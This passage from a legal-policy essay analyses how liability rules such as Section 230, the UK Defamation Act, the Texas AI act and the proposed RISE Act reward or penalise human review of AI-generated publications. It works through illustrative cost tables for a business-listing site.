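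Their list shows why a failure to catch errors weakens the case for some of these laws more than others. Article 14 aims mainly at correction, so experiments on automation bias are directly relevant to it. Article 22 of the GDPR also lets a person explain their circumstances to somebody who can respond, which has some value even if the decision stays the same. Article 50(4) aims at both correction and accountability. A named editor helps a reader with a complaint, but helps less if that editor approves 400 articles a day.

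To correct errors, reviewers need the information that would reveal them, enough time to check, and the authority to reject what they find. The dentist's reviewer needs the register of license numbers more than extra time with the summary. If the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits are right, OpenAI's investigators had the information they needed but not the authority to call the police. The Commission's guidelines cover authority and fact-checking well, but let the publisher decide how much time reviewers get.

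Someone who thinks most review is worthless could welcome a rule that makes approval legally risky, because firms would then have to review well or not at all. Whether firms would choose to review well depends on the cost. In the listing site example, 4,000 summaries mention a crime or a lost license, and 400 of them are false. An unreviewed false summary has a 0.1% chance of costing $50,000, and reviewers earn $20 an hour. A reviewer catches 20% of the false summaries with a one-minute glance, 85% by spending five minutes with the register, and 95% by spending ten minutes. The table uses these invented figures to add wages to expected payments.

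| Review | False summaries published | Approval raises the risk tenfold | Approval leaves the risk alone | Any approval cuts the risk by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| One-minute glance | 320 | $161,300 | $17,300 | $2,900 |
| Five minutes with the register | 60 | $36,700 | $9,700 | $7,000 |
| Ten minutes with the register | 20 | $23,300 | $14,300 | $13,400 |

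If approval raises the risk tenfold, the site does best to review nothing. The penalty eliminates worthless cursory reviews, but it also eliminates the five-minute check that would have spared 340 people a false accusation. If approval doesn't change the risk, the site chooses the five-minute check even without a legal standard for review, because it still pays for the errors its reviewers miss.

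Green's criticism applies most strongly to the last column. If any approval greatly reduced the site's risk, the site would choose the glance and publish 320 false summaries. If only a check against the register did so, it would choose the five-minute check. The evidence of weak review therefore supports setting standards for review before rewarding it, but gives little reason to penalize everyone who tries it.

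A standard based on minutes spent reviewing would be easy to evade, since an editor can leave an article open while doing something else. A firm could measure performance more directly by planting known errors in the articles its editors check, then removing any they miss before the articles are published. If the editors caught 40 of 50, the firm could estimate their catch rate at 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because an editor who catches every misspelled name may still approve an article about the wrong dentist.

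## Reforms that would stop penalizing review or start rewarding it

Legislatures can encourage human review of what automated systems publish by reducing firms' liability for mistakes their reviewers miss, or by increasing it for mistakes in material nobody reviewed. Britain has taken the first approach for websites that moderate users' posts, and American lawmakers and scholars have proposed versions of both. Reducing liability for missed mistakes stops the law from penalizing review, but it often saves a firm less than a reviewer's wages.

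### What each change is worth to the listing site

In the opening example, reviewers who read all 100,000 summaries on the business-listing site would catch 400 of the 500 unlawful ones, but their approval would raise the risk of a $50,000 payment from 0.1% to 1%. The table compares that starting point with four reforms, using the same invented figures and leaving out wages.

| Rule | Expected payments without review | Expected payments with review | What review saves per summary |
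|---|---|---|---|
| Approval raises the risk tenfold | $25,000 | $50,000 | Nothing; it costs 25 cents |
| Status-neutral: approval leaves the risk at 0.1% | $25,000 | $5,000 | 20 cents |
| Full immunity for reviewed summaries | $25,000 | $0 | 25 cents |
| Unreviewed summaries carry the same 1% risk as reviewed ones | $250,000 | $50,000 | $2.00 |
| Unreviewed summaries carry a 1% risk; reviewed ones are immune | $250,000 | $0 | $2.50 |

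Under a status-neutral rule, a one-minute review saves the site 20 cents a summary but costs 33 cents in wages. Full immunity for reviewed summaries would raise the saving to 25 cents, which is still less than the wages. No reward for review can save the site more than that, because 25 cents is all it expects to pay per summary if it checks nothing. If the risk of unreviewed summaries rose to 1%, that limit would rise too, and review would be worth $2 a summary.

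Adding immunity to that higher risk would not be worthwhile. It would raise the saving from $2 to $2.50, but $2 already covers the cost of a careful check, and the 100 businesses whose false summaries slipped past the reviewers would get no compensation. A five-second click on "approve", which costs less than 3 cents, would also earn the same immunity as a six-minute check of the license register.

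Raising the legal risk of publishing unreviewed text would increase the site's spending on reviewers and expected payments from $25,000 to about $83,000. If the summaries earn less than 83 cents each, the site might close or stop mentioning crimes and licenses, much as Craigslist dropped its personal ads.

### Moderation that doesn't count against a website

In England and Wales, section 5 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, in force since January 2014, gives a website operator a defense to a libel claim if it shows that somebody else posted the statement. Under section 5(12), the operator doesn't lose the defense "by reason only of the fact that the operator of the website moderates" what others post.

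A claimant can defeat the defense by proving that she couldn't identify the person who posted the statement well enough to sue, that she sent the operator a notice of complaint, and that the operator failed to respond as the regulations require. She can also defeat it by proving that the operator acted with malice. The official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* give the examples of inciting the post or colluding with its author.

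A moderator who reads a defamatory review without noticing the problem has done neither. The British defense therefore covers the case that worried Kuczerawy under the EU's protection for voluntary checks, in which a moderator looks for one kind of illegality and misses another. In the calculation, q1 falls to q0, at least until someone complains.

Section 5(12) is less clear about reviewers who do more than approve or delete, because Parliament didn't define "moderates". If an employee rewrites a customer's review, as the operator of the German clinic portal did, a claimant could argue that the site posted the new wording itself. Human pre-approval also raises the question of who posted the content, as it did for LiveJournal, because the moderator's click makes the post public. The claimant would probably lose that argument, since treating the click as posting would deprive many moderated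 sites of the protection. But the defense doesn't cover the listing site's own summaries, because the site's model wrote them and the site posted them.

Firms gain nothing from sham human review under this rule. Approving content earns no reward, so courts don't need to ask whether the reviewer was paying attention. The rule hurts victims who know who defamed them but can't collect damages. If a dentist knows that a former patient wrote a false online review of her, the site keeps its defense even if it ignores her complaint. She may recover nothing if the patient has moved abroad or has no money.

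### Protection that depends on reasonable care

In 2017 the law professor Danielle Citron and the writer Benjamin Wittes proposed limiting Section 230 to platforms that take "reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses" of their services. A later version covers only unlawful uses that clearly cause serious harm. A judge would consider how well the platform generally handles the kind of harm in dispute, not how well it handled one post. A blog with a few comments a day would have to answer complaints faster than a social network with millions.

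This is a due-care defense, and it makes it riskier for a site not to review. A site that checks nothing might lose its immunity, while a site with a sound process would keep it even when a reviewer makes a mistake. The dentist could sue a careless site over a customer's false review, but she would get nothing from a careful site that missed it, so victims like her would bear the harm from good reviewers' ordinary mistakes.

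A firm could try to qualify with a strict written policy and a complaint form, even if nobody reads the complaints. A judge could prevent this by asking how many complaints the firm received, how long it took to answer them and how many it upheld, since a firm that had reviewed its complaints would have those numbers.

Congress has not enacted the proposal. The SCAM Act, a bill with a narrower version, would bar platforms from showing paid fraudulent advertisements without taking reasonable steps to prevent them, such as verifying the advertiser's identity. As of August 3, 2026, the bill had not advanced beyond introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

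In *Reasonableness as Censorship*, Armijo (2020) argues that reasonable care is a bad test for firms as different as Facebook, Wikipedia, a dating app and a newspaper's comment section. Because these firms share no common practice, juries would probably measure them all against the largest platforms. He compares this with Uber's use of location data to monitor its drivers. Once Uber does this, a jury may think a ride company is careless if it doesn't do the same, even if the company is new and can't afford to.

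Armijo expects the same to happen with moderation software. Large platforms would develop it, courts would come to treat it as the standard of care, and smaller rivals would fail to meet it. Software is much cheaper than it was in 2020, which weakens his point about small firms, but the rest of his argument matters more for human review now. Meta reported this year that its AI systems made fewer mistakes than its human reviewers. If courts accept such results, a platform that relies on people may have to justify that choice, and a reasonable-care defense could speed up the replacement of reviewers.

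### The case for leaving Section 230 alone

For material that users supply, Section 230 already does most of what a status-neutral rule would do. The gossip site Dirty World kept its protection even though its staff chose every post. Judges can often apply this defense at the start of a case, and Goldman objects that a reasonableness test would replace it with a long and expensive inquiry into how the firm moderates. This would be hardest on small firms, which can least afford a long case even if they win.

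Armijo adds that platforms would delete too much. A single post is worth almost nothing to a platform and a lawsuit over it could be expensive, so the platform has a financial reason to delete anything doubtful. He also thinks the First Amendment would block much of the new liability, because moderation is a form of editing even when software does it. Justice Barrett has since questioned whether that holds when a language model makes the judgment.

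Another of Armijo's points suggests that weakening Section 230 could bring back the penalty on review. Negligence law generally treats people who cause harm more harshly than people who fail to prevent it. In *Scott v. Hull* (1970), an Ohio court excused building owners who had left defamatory graffiti on their wall after a complaint, because leaving it there was not a positive act of publication. Armijo would treat a platform that fails to remove a post the same way. But a reviewer who approves a post before it appears has acted. Without Section 230, a court that followed *Scott* might excuse a site that posts everything automatically and hold a site with a reviewer liable. Not all courts have taken that view. In 1952 a California court held that a tavern owner could be liable for failing to remove a defamatory message from a bathroom wall.

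Leaving Section 230 unchanged gives firms almost no legal reason to check what users post. Review saves a site little if the site expects to pay almost nothing for its users' libels. A dentist falsely accused by an anonymous user has no claim against the site hosting the accusation, however easily the site could have found the mistake. Keeping Section 230 makes sense if the only goal is to stop the law from discouraging review, but using the law to help fund review requires a rule that makes firms pay more for material they haven't read.

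### Blocking a falsehood after a complaint

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Eugene Volokh proposes a duty for AI companies that begins when they receive a complaint. In his example, a chatbot accuses a man of a federal crime and attributes invented quotations to real publications. The man writes to the company that the quotations appear nowhere, so someone there now has good reason to know that the output is false.

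Without retraining its model, the company could keep a table of false assertions and run a program that checks each answer against the table before the user sees it. The program would sometimes block harmless mentions of the man and sometimes miss a reworded version of the accusation. Volokh would require only reasonable steps. A company that took them would be safe from a claim of knowing falsehood, and one that ignored the complaint would be liable, like a bookshop that keeps selling a book after learning that it contains a libel.

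He would not require the company to investigate who is right when a chatbot accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the accused person denies it. That exception shouldn't defeat the dentist's claim, because the state's records accuse a different person of the same name. No credible source has accused her, and checking her license number would prove this in minutes.

Blocking after notice doesn't penalize review, because the knowledge comes from the victim whether or not the firm employs reviewers. But it gives the firm little reason to check anything in advance. Suppose 50 of the 500 businesses with false summaries complain, and an employee earning $20 an hour spends half an hour on each complaint. The site pays $500 instead of the $33,000 that full review costs. The other 450 businesses may never find out why customers stopped calling, and the 50 that did complain get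 nothing under this rule for the harm done before they wrote.

A firm could comply badly by blocking one exact sentence while letting the model rephrase it, or by stopping the model from mentioning the complainant at all. A court could test for the first problem by asking the model the same question in 50 different wordings and counting how often the accusation returns. The second is harder to detect, and readers would lose true information without knowing it. A restaurant that really failed an inspection might complain to get that result.

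No statute imposes the duty Volokh proposes. He presents it as an application of existing law, and it covers only claims that depend on knowledge or recklessness. His Volokh Conspiracy post *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* compares negligence claims to suits over badly designed products. Judge Adams moved toward his position when she refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit against Google, though she ruled before either side had produced evidence. Congress has enacted a notice rule for a different harm. According to Steptoe's summary, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after notice to remove sexual images published without consent.

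### Texas protects firms that find their own violations

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Plural Policy's *HB 149* (2025), protects firms that discover their own violations. The act bars firms from, for example, designing AI systems to encourage suicide or using them with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A court may not hold a firm liable under the act if the firm discovered the violation through testing or feedback from someone else. Discovery through an internal review also protects the firm, but only if the firm substantially complies with a recognized risk-management framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI.

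The framework condition puts internal review at a disadvantage. A company that finds a violation through internal review must follow a framework to qualify for the defense, but one that finds it through a test or a customer complaint does not. The defense also requires a firm to find the violation but doesn't mention fixing it. A separate provision gives every firm 60 days to fix a violation after a warning from the attorney general, and requires documents and policy changes as proof. A judge might decide that the legislature expected firms to fix violations in both cases. Read literally, though, the defense could protect a firm that found a violation through a test and did nothing about it.

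The defense may seldom matter, because most of the bans require intent. A company that tests its system and finds a harmful result it never intended usually hasn't broken the act. The dentist's libel suit would still go ahead under the usual rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the firm can't cure, and victims can't collect damages under it.

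A legislature could apply the idea to libel and protect a firm only for falsehoods that it both found and corrected. If the listing site checked a 1% sample, it would spend $333 and find four of the five false summaries in it. Each carries $50 of expected liability, so the protection would be worth $200, less than the cost of the review. The review would save money only if the site used the results to reduce errors outside the sample. If an engineer used them to find and repair a flaw in how the model matches names, and the repair halved the number of false summaries, expected payments would fall by $12,500.

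### The RISE Act and the professional in the middle

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would protect the developer of an AI system from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses the system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a description of the model's training, testing and limits, along with the main instructions that govern its behavior. The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new kind of failure, and would still be liable for recklessness or willful misconduct.

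In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's sponsor, explained that professionals would still have to verify the system's output and stand behind their advice. So the presence of a human reviewer would give the developer immunity while leaving the reviewer liable. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this arrangement well.

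The client could end up with nobody to sue. Suppose an AI system leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, and a doctor checks the answer with reasonable care but misses the omission. The doctor wasn't negligent. The developer may have been, but it is immune, so the patient bears the loss. People other than the client could also bear losses, such as someone falsely accused of fraud in a lawyer's AI-written letter.

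The bill defines a professional as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using such tools, but a developer wouldn't have to prove that anyone had examined the answer in dispute. A telehealth company could have one doctor sign hundreds of AI-written replies a day. An injured patient might argue that this doctor exercised no judgment, so the immunity doesn't apply. If courts accepted this argument, the developer's protection would depend on conduct it can't see.

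Another bill, the Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act, sets stricter requirements for the reviewer. It would stop insurers that run private Medicare plans from using AI output to deny requests for treatment unless a qualified physician reviews the decision. The physician would have to attest to using independent medical judgment, and the government could audit the process. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe listed both bills as introduced but not advanced. The RISE Act's proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, had already passed.

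### The case against any shield for AI output

The digital rights group Public Knowledge opposes all such protection. *Sorry Sydney*, which it wrote soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, argues that lawsuits are one of the few checks on companies that release risky products early. If those companies were protected, it says, they would keep the profits while other people suffered the harm. Matt Perault had argued for partial protection because the threat of litigation would make companies restrict their products. Public Knowledge replied that some restriction would be welcome. It accepted that small companies are less able to afford lawsuits, but pointed out that the same is true of small restaurants, which get no special protection when they poison people.

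Public Knowledge was willing to reconsider if AI tools proved useful and frivolous suits held them back. The tools have since proved useful, but there is still little evidence that frivolous suits are holding them back, since companies have kept expanding them despite the suits.

A general shield from liability would also discourage review. If a court treats the listing site as the author of its summaries, the site may face a 1% risk of liability for each false one, which makes review worth $2 a summary. If a shield cut that risk to 0.1% whether or not anyone had checked the summary, review would be worth 20 cents and the site would dismiss its reviewers.

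In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection in claims over generative AI. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* reports that critics said the bill would damage American competitiveness. The paper prefers laws against specific harms such as deepfakes.

The federal bills of late 2026 mostly concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them and describes only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, as dealing directly with human oversight. The draft would let a federal AI center require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" while they develop advanced models. This oversight means people supervising AI research, not editors checking published text. The draft would also make developers liable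 for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would raise the cost of letting an agent act without approval.

Two other proposals could increase liability more generally. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies in a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If a duty of care covered false statements about people, a firm could cite its use of human reviewers as evidence that it had met the duty. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

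### Keeping safety work out of evidence

A different kind of reform leaves liability rules unchanged but limits how a plaintiff can use a reviewer's work as evidence. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already does a little of this. If a firm takes a precaution after an injury, the injured person can't use the precaution to prove that the firm was negligent. Most states have a similar rule.

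Suppose the site publishes its false summary about the dentist in March and hires an editor in May to check every claim about a license. Rule 407 bars the dentist from using the hiring to prove that the site was careless in March. But if a reviewer had written "is this the right dentist?" before publication, the rule would not keep the note out, because it was written before the harm occurred. The rule therefore protects a firm that starts reviewing after an accident much better than one that was reviewing all along. Even for the firm that starts later, the protection is limited. Many courts let plaintiffs use the investigation that led to the change, and if the site denies that it controlled the text, the dentist may be able to use the hiring to show that it did.

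American medicine has a broader protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can report errors to outside patient-safety organizations, and in most lawsuits patients can't obtain those reports, though they can still obtain the medical records. A similar privilege for AI publishing could cover the results of sampling and the discussions about them, so that a firm could measure its error rate without creating evidence for plaintiffs to use against it.

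A privilege for internal reviews would help firms that look for errors, and it would help the public if those firms fixed what they found. It would hurt victims who need the review documents to prove that managers ignored a warning. If such a privilege had covered OpenAI's internal reviews, the Tumbler Ridge families might never have learned that investigators had reportedly recommended calling the police. A firm could also hide embarrassing emails by sending them through its safety team. To limit that, a legislature could exclude source documents, approval decisions and any order overruling a reviewer from the privilege.

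Many firms may not want to keep their review records secret. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, written by lawyers for Bloomberg Government, advises firms to keep a detailed audit trail, which can show good faith and may reduce punitive damages. It also recommends human review of sensitive subjects, such as crime and health, as evidence of diligence. A fair privilege would make a firm choose between keeping its review records secret and using them to show care. If the firm used them, the plaintiff could see all of them, including the unfavorable ones.

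### Proof that somebody really checked

Any rule that rewards review needs a way to distinguish actually checking an item from just clicking through it. Records of how long reviewers spend on each item are easy to evade, but they can expose the worst cases, since nobody can compare a summary with a license register in four seconds.

A court can learn more from the number of rejections. If 0.5% of the site's summaries are unlawful and a good reviewer catches 80% of them, that reviewer should reject about four in every 1,000. An attentive reviewer would have about a 13% chance of rejecting none of 500 summaries, so a day without rejections is weak evidence of inattention. Over 1,000 summaries, about two days' work, the chance falls to 2%. A firm could get around this test by telling reviewers to reject a few summaries at random, and a better model would reduce the expected number of rejections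 even if reviewers were attentive.

A test with planted errors is harder to cheat on, because a team that rejected summaries at random would miss nearly all the errors. If a legislature required reviewers to catch at least 35 of 50 planted errors, a team that catches 80% of errors would pass about 97% of the time, and one that catches 60% would pass about 10% of the time. A team that glances at each summary and catches 20% would have almost no chance. At a minute each, reading 50 extra summaries costs about $17. An outside auditor would have to write the errors and keep them secret, since a firm that set its own test could make it easy.

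A reviewer also needs the power to reject. To judge whether reviewers had that power, a court could look at how often managers overruled them and whether the firm paid them by the number of items they approved. The Right to Override Act, another bill that Steptoe listed as only introduced, would protect the judgment of health professionals who overrule AI output and give them whistleblower protection. Editors have no equivalent protection, although the experiments with mock jurors suggest that they too may face blame for disagreeing with software.

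These records could hurt the firm that keeps them. If a site's reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the site has written evidence that it probably publishes one in five of the falsehoods they see. If plaintiffs could use that figure to show carelessness, a cautious lawyer would advise against running the test. A due-care defense could address this by counting a passing score as evidence of care and barring plaintiffs from using it to prove fault. The dentist could still rely on what the reviewer knew about her own summary.
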